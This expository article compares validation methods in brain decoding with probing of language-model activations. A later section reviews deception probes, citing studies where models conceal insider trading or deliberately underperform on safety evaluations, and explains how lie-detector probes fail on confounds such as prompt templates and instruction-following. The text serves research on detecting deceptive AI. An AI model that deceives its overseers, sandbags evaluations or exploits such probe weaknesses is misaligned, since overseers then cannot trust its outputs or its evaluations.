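# Brain-decoding validation methods and the interpretability of language models

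## Reading brains and reading language models

Brain decoding is the attempt to infer, from recordings of brain activity, what a person is seeing, hearing or trying to say. Neuroscientists have practised it since the early 2000s, at first with simple pictures and more recently with whole sentences. Interpretability, the branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out what goes on inside artificial neural networks, has a similar method. A researcher records the numbers a language model computes while processing a text, then trains a second system to turn those numbers into a label or a description. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, trace this method to neuroscience, from which several machine-learning groups adopted it around 2016.

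In both brain decoding and language model interpretability, a decoder, meaning a fitted map from recordings to a stimulus, label or text, always produces some output, and that output can look right for reasons that have little to do with the recording. The decoder may have memorised its training examples, relied on a coincidental feature of the experiment, or filled gaps with things people commonly say. Neuroscientists have dealt with these errors for longer and have developed controls against them. How well those controls suit language models depends on what researchers can measure in each field.

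### What the instruments record

The survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compares eight families of brain-recording methods, including functional magnetic resonance imaging, magnetoencephalography and implanted electrodes.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly, through changes in the oxygen level of the blood, as *Natural Image Reconstruction From fMRI Using Deep Learning* explains. The scanner divides the brain into a grid of small boxes, called voxels, and records one number for each voxel every second or so. A voxel two or three millimetres across is small for a method that requires no surgery, but it still contains many neurons. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* puts the number at about 40,000 for a 3 mm voxel in V1, the region of the cortex where signals from the eyes first arrive. Each fMRI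 value therefore averages activity across many neurons and over time.

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic field that electrical impulses in the brain create (Live Science, *New AI model converts your thought into full written speech*). Its sensors sit outside the skull and follow activity from one millisecond to the next, which fMRI cannot do, but each sensor receives a mixture of signals from a wide area.

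Implanted electrodes measure neurons most directly. A surgeon places arrays of fine needles in the cortex, where they record the electrical spikes of single cells or small groups. Their weakness is coverage, since even a large implant has a few hundred electrodes and the human brain has tens of billions of neurons.

### Fitting and testing a decoder

Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, explain decoding with a very simple example. A person repeatedly views a picture of either a cat or a dog while a scanner records the response of each voxel. A linear classifier multiplies each response by a weight, adds up the products, and returns "cat" if the sum passes a threshold and "dog" if it does not. Fitting the classifier means searching for the weights that most often give the right label on a set of training recordings. With hundreds of voxels and only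 a few dozen recordings, some combination of weights will nearly always do well on the training set, even if the recordings contain no information about the picture. Because of this overfitting, accuracy should be measured on recordings that were not used to fit the classifier.

*Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain* (Kamitani and Tong, 2005) reported one of the field's founding results, using a classifier of this kind. Kamitani and Tong showed four people striped patterns at eight different tilts, 22.5 degrees apart. Each pattern flashed on and off for 16 seconds, and each person saw every tilt 20 to 24 times. Neurons in V1 that prefer the same tilt are grouped in columns, which in monkeys are at most half a millimetre wide. The voxels in this study measured 3 mm, so success seemed unlikely. Kamitani and Tong supposed that each voxel would, by chance, respond slightly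 more to some tilts than to others, and that these small biases would add up across many voxels. For each tilt they fitted a detector, a weighted sum over 400 voxels in V1 and the neighbouring area V2, and they predicted the tilt whose detector had the highest output.

They then predicted the tilt for each recording with a decoder fitted on the other recordings, a procedure called cross-validation. The root mean squared error was 17.9 degrees for the best participant and 31.2 degrees for the worst. Guessing would have given about 52.8 degrees.

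Such a score shows that the recordings carry information about the tilt, but not where that information comes from. For instance, people might move their eyes slightly differently for each pattern, which would alter activity across the whole visual cortex. Kamitani and Tong therefore showed two patterns at once, one on each side of the visual field, because each half of the brain processes the opposite side. Activity in one hemisphere identified the pattern on the opposite side 96.1% of the time and the pattern on its own side 54.9% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Eye movements would have affected both hemispheres alike, so they cannot explain the gap. Decoding was also at chance for voxels in parts of V1 and V2 that the patterns did not stimulate. These failures are much of what makes the study persuasive, because decoding based on the visual cortex's response to a pattern should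 fail in both cases.

Twenty years later, the best decoders produce running text. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoder used by a man with paralysis and severely impaired speech caused by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the motor neurons. Four arrays of 64 electrodes record from the part of his cortex that controls speaking. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network converts the recordings into probabilities for the 39 speech sounds of American English, and language models then search for the most likely sequence of words in a vocabulary of more than 125,000. The decoder got 99.2% of the words right in tests where the researchers showed him sentences on a screen, asked him to try to say them, and counted every missing, extra or wrong word.

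He also used the device at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences with it. There is no independent record of what he meant to say, so the accuracy of these sentences is based on his own ratings. He rated 53.3% as correct at once and repaired another 12.9% by hand. Including those he called "mostly correct" brings the total to 92%. These figures do not measure the same thing as the 99.2%, which comes from prompted sentences with a known right answer. Card and colleagues acknowledge that free conversation did not consistently reach the accuracy of the prompted tests.

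Decoders that work from outside the skull make many more errors. *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) reports an average word error rate of 39% for nine people recorded with MEG while they typed 22,000 sentences. The decoder includes a language model, and without it the word error rate is 55%, according to *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* (The Decoder). But the language model also raises the share of wrong letters from 28% to 31%, because it is built to produce fluent sentences even where the brain signal does not support them. For one participant, the target was "cars are not allowed on this road" and the output was "had she not fallen down the stairs", which gives a reader who sees only the output no reason to doubt it.

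A decoder that puts text on a screen may have chosen the right sentence from a list of candidates, produced a word-for-word transcript, or recovered the gist. Yang and colleagues distinguish these three achievements and point out that each requires its own test.

### Tokens, activations, probes and verbalizers

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are common words and fragments of words. For example, "unreadable" might become "un", "read" and "able". The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors.

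Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* gives a toy example of such a step. A layer receives the numbers 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, multiplies them by a grid of nine weights, replaces any negative result with zero, and outputs 0.67, 1.57 and 0. Layers in a language model do this on a much larger scale. They also mix in information from earlier tokens, so the same word gets a different vector in a different sentence. The model uses the last layer's vectors to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

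An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. A fairly small model might have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. A ten-token sentence then produces 320 activations, or about 1.3 million numbers, and a researcher can save all of them. The target model is the model under study, and an activation reader is any method that reports what the target model's activations contain.

The older kind of activation reader is the probe, a small classifier or regression, often a linear one. For example, a researcher may want to know whether the activation for "cabinet" in "the keys to the cabinet" carries the information that the subject is plural, even though "cabinet" is singular. The researcher runs a few thousand similar phrases through the target model, saves the activation for the last token of each at, say, layer 15, and fits a linear classifier to label the subjects as singular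 or plural. This classifier has the same form as the cat-and-dog classifier, with 4,096 activation values in place of the voxels. If it labels new phrases correctly, the activations carry information about the subject's number in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

A probe can only return the labels its designer thought of, a limit that verbalizers avoid because they are language models that receive another model's activations and describe them or answer questions about them in words. Suppose the target model has processed "Walking along the canal, they stopped on the bank". The researcher inserts the activation for "bank" into the verbalizer's computation at the position of a placeholder token and asks what the word means here. A good answer would be "the edge of a waterway".

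As the MEG example suggested, this freedom has a drawback. A verbalizer's output draws on everything it learned about canals, banks and plausible answers. If it only reconstructs the sentence about the canal, it achieves the goal of brain decoding, but the researcher, who supplied the sentence, learns nothing new.

### Decoding, encoding and the purpose of a probe

Researchers can also fit the map in the other direction. If X is the system's activity (voxels or activations) and Y is the features of interest, such as the tilt of a pattern or the grammatical role of a word, then a decoder maps X to Y and an encoding model maps Y to X. Ivanova and colleagues call both "probes", but nearly all the probes that machine-learning researchers had built by 2021 were decoders, and the term still usually means a decoder.

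A decoder shows whether Y can be predicted from X, regardless of what else X contains. An encoding model shows how much of the variation in X the features account for. Kriegeskorte and Douglas illustrate the difference with two voxels. The first contains a signal s plus some noise n, and the second contains only the same noise n. The best decoder subtracts the second voxel from the first, because (s + n) − n = s, and so it gives a large weight to a voxel with no information about the stimulus. The weights would therefore be misleading as a map of where the brain represents the stimulus. An encoding model uses the stimulus to predict each voxel separately, so it would correctly find that the stimulus explains nothing in the second one.

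An encoding model can also be used for decoding. In *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*, Kay, Naselaris and colleagues (2008) recorded fMRI from two people looking at 1,750 photographs, and fitted a model of how each voxel's response depends on the position, orientation and fineness of detail in the image. They then showed both people 120 new photographs, used the model to predict the activity each one would produce, and matched each recording to the photograph whose prediction correlated best with it. This picked the right photograph 92% of the time for one person and 72% for the other, compared with 0.8% for guessing. These scores used recordings averaged over 13 showings of each photograph; with single showings, they fell to 51% and 32%. Kay and colleagues attributed the difference between the two people to noise, based on each person's noise ceiling, an estimate of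 the best score any model could reach with recordings of that quality.

A researcher designing a probe makes two choices, the direction of the map and its expressivity, or how complicated the map can be. Ivanova and colleagues hold that both choices should depend on what the researcher wants to find out, and they match five goals to designs.

The least demanding goal is predictability, meaning that some function maps the activations to the property. Researchers can test for this with a decoder of any power, but success then reveals little about the system. Neuroscientists speak of "decoding from the retina" because a strong enough decoder could identify objects from retinal cells, which do not recognise objects. Processing can lose information about the input but cannot add any. So if layer 2 receives information about a property Y only through layer 1, then I(Y; X₁) ≥ I(Y; X₂), where X₁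 and X₂ are the layers' activations and I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. An unlimited decoder will therefore do at least as well on the early layer as on the late one, and its scores cannot show where in the network anything happens. They also do not show that the property matters to the system. Ivanova and colleagues cite an experiment by Ravichander and others in which probes recovered a property that the experimenters had inserted at random into half of the inputs.

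A researcher who wants to learn which of two feature sets better describes what a layer represents is better off with an encoding model. Both the sounds and the grammar of a sentence may be decodable from a brain region, but if the sounds predict far more of its activity, the region is closer to a processor of sound. The comparison can be unfair if one feature set is much richer than the other. A feature set that lists every letter of the sentence will almost certainly predict activations better than a set of grammatical labels because it is richer, but it would explain very little. Variance partitioning, which divides the explained variation among overlapping feature sets, solves part of this problem.

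Both kinds of map rest on correlation, so neither can establish that the system uses a feature, but they can guide an intervention. Researchers can use an encoding model to find individual units that respond strongly to a feature, or a decoder to find a pattern spread over a whole layer. They then delete or alter those units or that pattern and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. How expressive the map should be for this purpose is an open question. Some researchers suspect that simple probes are more likely to find the features that matter causally, but as of 2021 nobody had shown this systematically. Even a successful intervention leaves the mechanism uncertain. If removing information about parts of speech from an early layer harms the output, the model may still do the relevant processing several layers later.

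A feature is usable if the next stage of the system could easily extract it. Testing for usability requires a decoder that resembles that next stage. Neuroscientists have commonly chosen a linear decoder, reasoning that a downstream neuron roughly sums its inputs. Ivanova and colleagues doubt that this assumption always holds. Branches of real neurons compute nonlinear functions, and so do most steps from one layer of a language model to the next, so a linear probe can miss information that the system can easily use. They mention an alternative from Voita and Titov, who measure how complex a map is needed to extract the feature, which gives a degree of difficulty instead of a yes-or-no answer.

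The remaining goal is to discover emergent structure, and here the hypothesis is about the form of the map. If a simple map succeeds in a highly nonlinear network, that is evidence about how the network organises its information. For example, in their 2019 work on the structural probe, Hewitt and Manning looked for a linear transformation of a model's activations that would make the distance between two words match the number of steps between them in the sentence's grammatical tree, and they found one that came close. The same accuracy from a more flexible probe would have been less interesting.

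The scheme is useful for judging claims about activations, because an accuracy that is adequate for one goal can be nearly worthless for another. A company that wants a probe to flag dangerous requests needs predictability on the requests users will actually send. A researcher who says that a model relies on its representation of danger when it refuses is making a causal claim, which no accuracy figure can establish. The paper does not discuss verbalizers, but by its reasoning a verbalizer is a very expressive decoder, so the objections to powerful decoders should apply fully to it.

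### How models differ from brains

Researchers who study artificial networks have long noted that these are much easier to measure than brains. The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages, mostly with image-recognition networks in mind: complete recordings for any number of stimuli, no recording noise, freedom to intervene, and the chance for researchers at different institutions to study the same network. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, makes the same observation from a neuroscientist's perspective and proposes testing neuroscience's methods on artificial networks, where experimenters can check the resulting explanations directly. Lindsay adds that with perfect recordings, researchers can no longer blame gaps in an explanation on unrecorded regions.

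| | Brains | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | A blurred or partial sample of the activity, with noise | Every activation, exact except for tiny rounding differences |
| Repetition | A second showing meets a brain that has changed since the first | Any input can run again on an unchanged model |
| Input | The experimenter knows the stimulus, but not what else the person notices or thinks about | The experimenter knows the input text exactly, to the last token |
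| Editing | Difficult and coarse, above all in people | A researcher can set any internal value |
| Untrained copies | None | The same architecture with random weights |
| Object of study | Usually a sample of several people | Usually one model |

The contrast has exceptions in some rows. Neuroscientists can switch neurons on and off with light in animals, and Card and colleagues studied a single person. When a company keeps a language model's weights private, outside researchers generally cannot record the model's activations.

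## Which data to hold out

Kamitani and Tong tested their tilt decoder on further recordings of the same eight patterns, whereas Kay and colleagues tested their model on photographs they had not used to fit it. Both teams separated training data from test data, but their results support different claims. The tilt result shows that the visual cortex responds to eight familiar patterns consistently enough for a classifier to tell them apart. The photograph result shows that a fitted model can handle pictures that were absent from its training data. Researchers who report accuracy on held-out data therefore need to specify what was new about those data.

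### What each level supports

The easiest thing to hold out is a trial, one showing of a stimulus. A decoder that succeeds on new trials can recognise a repeated stimulus, but those trials may have much else in common with the training data. Scanning sessions consist of runs, continuous recordings of several minutes each, and the signal drifts during a run as the equipment warms up and the person's head moves. If cats appeared mostly in the first minutes of one run, a decoder could use the drift to tell them from dogs. Holding out whole runs makes the drift much harder to exploit.

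A run-level split may still put the same pictures in the training and test data, so the decoder could be recognising one photograph of a cat by its bright background. To make a claim about cats, researchers have to hold out stimuli and test on photographs of other cats. Even then, the decoder may only be sorting new pictures into categories from its training data, a known problem in image reconstruction. Holding out an entire category tests for this. Fitting a decoder on some people and testing it on someone else supports a claim about human brains beyond the sample.

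The right split depends on the intended use and is not always the most demanding one. Card and colleagues built their speech decoder for one user, so the appropriate test is new sentences from that user, and failure on another person would not matter.

### Circular analysis

Besides fitting a decoder's weights, researchers choose which voxels to include and how strongly to penalise large weights. If the test data influence those choices, the test score will be too high. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) calls this reuse of data "double dipping" and shows how large the effect can be.

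They used fMRI recordings of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Using all the runs, they selected voxels in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in object recognition, whose responses differed between any two conditions. They divided the data only after this selection, using odd runs for training and even runs for testing. The decoder identified both the type of object and the person's task with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. They then put random numbers through the same steps and got equivalent results. Among so many voxels, some will by chance respond alike in odd and even runs, and the selection step had picked those out. When they kept the test data out of the selection, accuracy fell to about 75% for the type of object and to chance for the task, so only the first finding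 was real, which could not be seen from the original scores.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues found this error in at least one analysis in 42% of the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. Another 14% described their methods too briefly to tell. Many of the distortions may have been small, and some main claims did not depend on the affected result, so the researchers did not conclude that the main claims of all the affected papers were wrong.

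Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, found a similar problem in studies that correlate brain activity with personality. They wrote to the researchers behind 55 articles and received details on 53. In 28 cases, the researchers had selected voxels because their activity correlated with a personality measure, and then reported the correlation in those same voxels. In a simulation with ten people and 10,000 voxels of pure noise, this procedure produced very high correlations and convincing scatterplots. Vul and colleagues also compared ten days of temperature readings from an Alaskan island with the prices of 3,315 stocks, kept the stocks that matched best, and obtained a spurious average correlation of −0.87.

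The remedy they suggest is to select voxels with half of the scanner runs and measure the effect with the other half. When data are too scarce for that, researchers can use nested cross-validation, which has an inner loop for choosing settings. Suppose they divide the recordings into five parts:

1. They set one part aside as the test set.
2. With the other four, they fit a decoder on three parts and score it on the fourth, for each candidate setting, until each of the four has served once as the validation set.
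3. They take the setting with the best average score, refit the decoder on all four parts, and test it once on the part they set aside.
4. They repeat all of this with each of the other parts as the test set.

The best-scoring setting may differ from round to round, so the final average measures how well the whole procedure works, including the choice of settings. The inner scores are usually a little too high because each chosen setting scored best partly by chance, but they are not the scores reported.

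### Leakage between neighbouring recordings

Information can leak from the test data into training even when nobody uses the test data to make a choice. Blood flow changes slowly, so fMRI recordings made a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is reading. If researchers randomly assign recordings to training and test sets, most test recordings will have a near-copy in the training set.

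In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) showed how much the choice of held-out data matters for "brain scores", which measure how well a language model's activations predict brain activity. The scores come from encoding models that use the activations as stimulus features. In an influential 2021 study, Schrimpf and others had split their data at random when comparing 43 models on three datasets. They found that GPT2-XL, a language model with 48 layers, scored highest, and that on one dataset it explained all the variation not due to measurement noise. They took this as evidence that the brain may, like GPT2-XL, be optimised for predicting the next word.

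Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the same datasets and concentrated on one in which people read short passages. Nine people read 96 passages of four sentences in one experiment, and six people read 72 passages of three or four sentences in another. Each person was scanned once after each sentence. A random split puts sentences from the same passage in both the training and test sets, while a contiguous split keeps each passage within one set.

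To measure the leak, they built a model that contains no information about language. Each passage has its own block of features, with similar values for neighbouring sentences. With a random split, a regression on these features can learn the typical brain activity during passage 12 from three of its sentences and use it to predict the activity for the fourth. With a contiguous split, the model is useless because the features for a held-out passage are zero throughout the training set, so the regression cannot learn weights for them.

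Under random splits, this empty model predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did in both experiments. It accounted for 81.5% of the variation that GPT2-XL explained in the first experiment and 62.7% in the second. Adding GPT2-XL to it raised the explained variation by only 15.3% and 37.7%. The early and late layers of GPT2-XL matched the brain best with random splits, but the middle layers did with contiguous splits. Across layers, scores from the two kinds of split had correlations of −0.929 and −0.764.

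With whole passages held out, GPT2-XL explained 3.2% and 3.7% of the variation, and simple features such as sentence length can account for much of that. The leak was smaller in a dataset from electrodes on the surface of the brain, which record faster changes, but the empty model still accounted for 56.8% of the variation GPT2-XL explained. In the third dataset, fMRI recordings of people listening to stories, the empty model explained more than 100 times as much variation as GPT2-XL under random splits. With whole stories held out, GPT2-XL did no better than guessing the average.

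Hadidi, Feghhi and Song later extended the analysis in *Nature Communications* and concluded that random splits had contributed to "influential but spurious" findings. They add that many studies in the field avoid the mistake.

### From recordings to activations

Text, like fMRI data, is a sequence, and *Open reviews* (2025), a commentary on this work, lists both among the kinds of data for which random splits leak. In a language model, the leak comes from shared context rather than a slow blood response. Each activation draws on all the earlier tokens, so the activations for tokens 50 and 51 of a document share 50 tokens of context.

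The levels of held-out data used in brain decoding also apply to language models, with some changes. A repeated trial has no useful counterpart, because running the same prompt twice produces the same activations, so a probe would be tested on exact copies of its training examples. The closest equivalent is another token from the same document.

| Held out in brain decoding | Nearest counterpart for activations | What success supports |
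|---|---|---|
| Trial | Some tokens of a document whose other tokens are in the training set | The probe recognises more of a text it has already met |
| Run | Whole documents or conversations | The probe works on new text from the same source |
| Stimulus | New wordings or prompt templates | The probe does not depend on fixed phrases |
| Category | Topics, datasets or languages | The probe picks up something that these have in common |
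| Person | Other models | The finding is not peculiar to one network |

The requirement is harder to meet for verbalizers. A verbalizer starts out as a general language model, so its pretraining data may include a publicly available test document, even if the researcher never trained it on that document.

A researcher training a probe to detect whether a hotel review is positive might collect 100 reviews, half of them positive and each 200 tokens long, and save the activation for every token at one layer. This gives 20,000 activations but only about 100 independent cases, because all 200 tokens of a review have the same label.

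If the researcher randomly assigns 80% of the tokens to training, each review will have about 160 tokens in the training set and 40 in the test set. The probe can then do well by recognising which review a token comes from, for example by learning that tokens from the review of a Lisbon hotel are positive. It could do well even if the researcher had labelled the reviews by tossing a coin. Assigning whole reviews, 80 to training and 20 to testing, removes this shortcut, and coin-toss labels would then give a score near 50%.

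Counting tokens also makes the result look far too precise. If the probe labels 75% of 4,000 test tokens correctly, treating the tokens as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. But if the probe tends to get a review entirely right or entirely wrong, there are effectively only 20 cases, and the margin is about 19 points. More generally, a standard formula gives the effective number of cases as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where N is the number of activations, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between members of a group. With N = 20,000 and m = 200, a ρ of 1 gives 100 cases and a ρ of 0.1 gives about 960. A property that changes from word to word, such as part of speech, will usually have a lower ρ than the sentiment of a whole review.

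*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) describes the same mistake in laboratory work, where researchers may count many measurements of one animal as if they came from many animals. In one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, 12% of the papers did this, and another 36% may have. Machine-learning researchers can avoid it more cheaply, since a thousand more documents usually cost less than one more animal. Some studies use one case per text from the start. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), for example, each row of a lie detector's training data is a whole transcript.

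Choosing a layer by its test score repeats the circular error of selecting voxels with all the runs. Suppose the target model has 32 layers, none of which contains information about sentiment, and the researcher fits a probe to each and reports the one with the best test score. With 20 test reviews, a single probe will score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. The best of 32 such probes would average about 73% if their errors were independent. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the true inflation will be smaller, but not zero. Feghhi and colleagues chose the best layer of GPT2-XL by its test score in one analysis, although this favoured the language model and so worked against their own argument.

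The solution is to choose the layer on a third set of documents and use the test set only once. A permutation test can also correct for the search over layers if it repeats the whole search for each permutation. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, apply the same rule to the type of probe. For each task, they pick the type that does best on validation data and report only its test score, because a researcher with a new problem would have no test scores to choose by.

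### Deception probes on unfamiliar data

A probe for deception has to work on data unlike its training set, because nobody can collect examples of every deceptive reply a model might produce. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) trains a linear classifier on very simple pairs, in which the same factual statement follows an instruction to pretend to be an honest person or an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The classifier learns to tell from the activations which instruction preceded the statement. The training data leave out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe cannot rely on whether the finished sentence is true.

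Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that this probe reached an AUC above 0.96 on tests in which a model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive reply a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and below 0.5 the probe tends to score honest replies higher. These results are good given that the probe was trained on sentences about blue whales, but it also flagged some entirely honest replies as deceptive.

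Natarajan and colleagues then applied the recipe to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten datasets. The AUC averaged 0.689. It was 0.984 on a dataset whose prompts explicitly tell the model to lie, and 0.374 on one whose prompts pressure the model to contradict facts it knows. They also trained a separate probe on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the remaining 20%, scoring at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

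The high 80/20 scores show that a linear classifier can separate the honest and deceptive replies within a dataset. They do not establish that it can detect deception, because the two groups may also differ in length, tone or subject. The probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues could not have learned these differences from the datasets, since it was not trained on them.

The choice of training instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, against 2.7% for the layer. When Natarajan and colleagues chose one pair of instructions on separate validation data, the average AUC rose only to 0.721. When they picked the best pair for each dataset by its results on that same dataset, it rose to 0.797. They call the second figure an "oracle" result and present it as a ceiling. This is appropriate because a search over 23 pairs will benefit from some luck. Further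 tests on synthetic data suggest that matching the instructions to a known type of deception often does help.

Holding out one aspect of the data is of little use if another still predicts the label. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about history scored a perfect 1.000 on lies about geography and science. But every lie in the study came from a prompt that began with the same invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. Because this template stayed the same when the topic changed, the probe may have learned to recognise the game, as the paper acknowledges.

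von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, designed an experiment that removes this kind of clue. They collected 8,916 responses from three language models, which answered factual questions either as a normal assistant or in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the original data, the instruction to play a role always goes with a false answer. In a second version, they placed both the true and the false answer after the same role-play instruction, so that only the answer differed.

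On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe based on honest and deceptive instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438. A probe from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reads the model's activations as it answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. That probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328. Other probes hardly changed, and one fell only from 0.906 to 0.901. Its training data paired true and false replies to identical prompts, so the prompt could not help the probe tell them apart.

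von Klinski and colleagues suspected that many probes detect whether a reply follows instructions. They tested this with questions for which the correct answer breaks a formatting rule and the wrong answer obeys it. Nearly all the earlier probes scored far below chance. They then trained a new probe on data that included instructions to answer incorrectly, and it scored 0.976 on the role-play test with the shared instruction. It also scored 1.000 on the formatting test, though that is less impressive because they had designed its training data with that problem in mind. Other confounders probably remain. On Gemma 4, the probe from Cooney and colleagues passed the formatting test and two similar ones almost perfectly, but still scored 0.171 on the role-play test.

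*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes failures like these to underspecification, which means that many different classifiers fit the training data equally well and researchers cannot tell from that data which will generalise. A larger random sample from the same source would not help. Researchers need examples for which the competing explanations predict different labels. A held-out dataset provides these only if it separates the features that the explanations rely on, which occur together in the training data.

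### Sparse-autoencoder probes

Giving the probe better inputs might avoid the problem. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few items, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. Many latents respond to something a person can name. If latents correspond to concepts, a probe built from a handful of them should be less likely to rely on patterns peculiar to the training set.

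Kantamneni and colleagues tested this idea on 113 classification tasks. For eight of them, they had test data that differed in kind from the training data, such as sentences in another language or cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Ordinary linear probes on the raw activations usually generalized better to this data than probes on the latents.

One task was to detect whether an English sentence contains the phrase "living room". A single latent, described as "mentions of living rooms", did this with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages, and the latent responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. It had detected an English expression, which is narrower than the concept its description suggests, and testing on more English sentences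 would not have revealed this.

Another latent distinguished human text from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, the ChatGPT texts tended to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. Any random split would preserve this accidental difference in both halves. The latent's description made the difference easier to notice, but the researchers found that they could also have discovered it with an ordinary probe by looking at the highest-scoring tokens.

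### Other models in place of other people

In language-model research, the nearest equivalent to holding out a person is holding out a model, but a probe fitted to one model usually cannot be applied to another. Position 1,507 in one model's activations has no particular relation to position 1,507 in another's, and the activations may differ in length. Neuroscientists face a milder version of this problem and commonly deal with it by mapping each person's voxels onto an average brain, but two networks have no shared anatomy to guide such a mapping.

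Researchers can reuse the same procedure across models by fitting a new probe to each one with the same training texts and checking whether the pattern of successes and failures recurs. Cooney and colleagues train new detectors for every model, including each fine-tuned variant (a copy that has received further training). But a fine-tuned variant is more like the same person at a later date than a different person. Its activations may still be close enough to the original's for an old probe to work, and a company that updates its model regularly would need to test whether they are.

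Whether a study needs to test other models depends on its claim. A company that monitors its own model needs to test on new conversations, and results from a competitor's model would add little. For a claim about language models in general, each model is one case, so the samples are very small. Natarajan and colleagues repeated their analysis of training instructions on a second model and obtained almost the same figure, 71.0%. von Klinski and colleagues found that probes failed the role-play test on all three of their models, often more severely on the two Gemma models than on Llama. But the Gemma models are successive versions from one developer and may share much of their training, so they count for less than two independent cases, just as 200 tokens from one hotel review count for less than 200 independent tokens.

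## Permutation tests and untrained networks as baselines

A score on properly held-out data means little until researchers know what the same analysis would produce if there were nothing to find. A permutation test simulates the case where the labels have no relation to the recordings. But a relation can also exist and be trivial, because the system merely passes its input along. Neuroscientists mostly guard against unrelated labels, but with language models a trivial relation is usually the bigger risk, and ruling it out takes a different comparison, such as a network with random weights.

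### Chance in small samples

With two equally common labels, guessing is right 50% of the time in the long run, but many brain-decoding studies have only a few dozen recordings. In 2015, Combrisson and Jerbi ran classifiers on random signals and got accuracies of 70% or more when the samples were small. If every answer were an independent coin toss, the lowest score out of 20 that a classifier would reach by luck less than 5% of the time would be 15, or 75%. That threshold is 59% with 100 items and 52.7% with 1,000.

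These thresholds assume that the answers are independent, but under cross-validation they are not, because the fitted classifiers share most of their training data. Cross-validation can also change the average accuracy expected by chance. Suppose a researcher has 50 recordings of cats and 50 of dogs, and tests each one with a classifier fitted on the other 99. When the test recording is a cat, the training set contains 49 cats and 50 dogs, so a classifier that finds no signal and falls back on the more common label will answer "dog". It will make the opposite mistake for every dog, so chance accuracy for this procedure is 0% rather than 50%.

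### The permutation test

A permutation test measures chance for the analysis that the researchers actually ran:

1. They run the whole analysis with the real labels and note the score.
2. They shuffle the labels among the items and leave the recordings as they are.
3. They run the whole analysis again on the shuffled labels, including the fitting and any choice of settings.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say B times, and count the b shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels.
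5. They calculate p = (1 + b)/(1 + B).

The p-value estimates how often a score this high would occur if the labels were unrelated to the recordings. The scores from the shuffles form the null distribution, or the null for short. The formula adds 1 to both counts because the real labelling is one of the possible arrangements. This also prevents a p-value of zero, so the lowest possible p-value with 999 shuffles is 0.001.

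For example, a probe might label 62 of 100 balanced items correctly. If 14 of 999 shuffles do at least as well, p = 15/1,000 = 0.015. The coin-toss calculation gives about 0.011.

Keeping the fitted probe in step 3 and resampling only the test items saves time but can produce too many false alarms. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, tested this shortcut while developing a method to detect whether a model's training data included a benchmark's questions. On simulated data with no effect, and with a threshold of 0.05, resampling the items gave false alarms in up to 8.7% of cases, while refitting the probe for each shuffle kept the rate between 2% and 2.5%. Refitting can also be fast. Braun used ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights, because its predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels. Once that matrix is computed, each shuffle takes a single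 multiplication. In one configuration, 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds, compared with a projected 1.9 hours for refitting from scratch.

### Labels that change slowly

Shuffling is valid only if the items are interchangeable, and successive moments of a recording are not. For example, a researcher might label each second of a film that someone watches in the scanner as indoors or outdoors. The label changes every few minutes, and the fMRI signal also drifts over minutes, so the two will often rise and fall together by accident. Shuffling the labels second by second makes them change much too fast to match any drift. The shuffled scores therefore stay close to 50%, which makes an accidental match between the original labels and the signal look far better than chance.

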